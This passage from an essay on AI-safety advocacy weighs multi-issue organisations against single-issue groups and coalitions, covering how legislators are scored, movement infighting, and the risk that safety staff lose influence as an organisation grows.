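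A multi-issue organisation's breadth becomes a handicap when it has to reward or punish politicians. Suppose it scores legislators on five votes, and a conservative supports frontier audits but opposes its position on the other four. She scores 20 per cent, and the organisation may run an advertisement against her, although she voted with it on its core issue. A single-issue organisation run like the Anti-Saloon League would have endorsed her. The multi-issue organisation could give the audit vote more weight, but members who joined over jobs or children would object.

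In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), academics named infighting and a lack of clear political objectives as the most important internal threats to a movement's success. A multi-issue organisation is exposed to both, and its safety staff may also lose control as the rest of the staff grows. Leicht warns that safety advocates could end up acting like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat". The founders could give the safety staff a veto over frontier deals, as a coalition might, but separating the causes later would be harder than leaving a coalition. A coalition partner can decline to sign the next letter, while a multi-issue organisation would have to close a department and explain the decision to its members.
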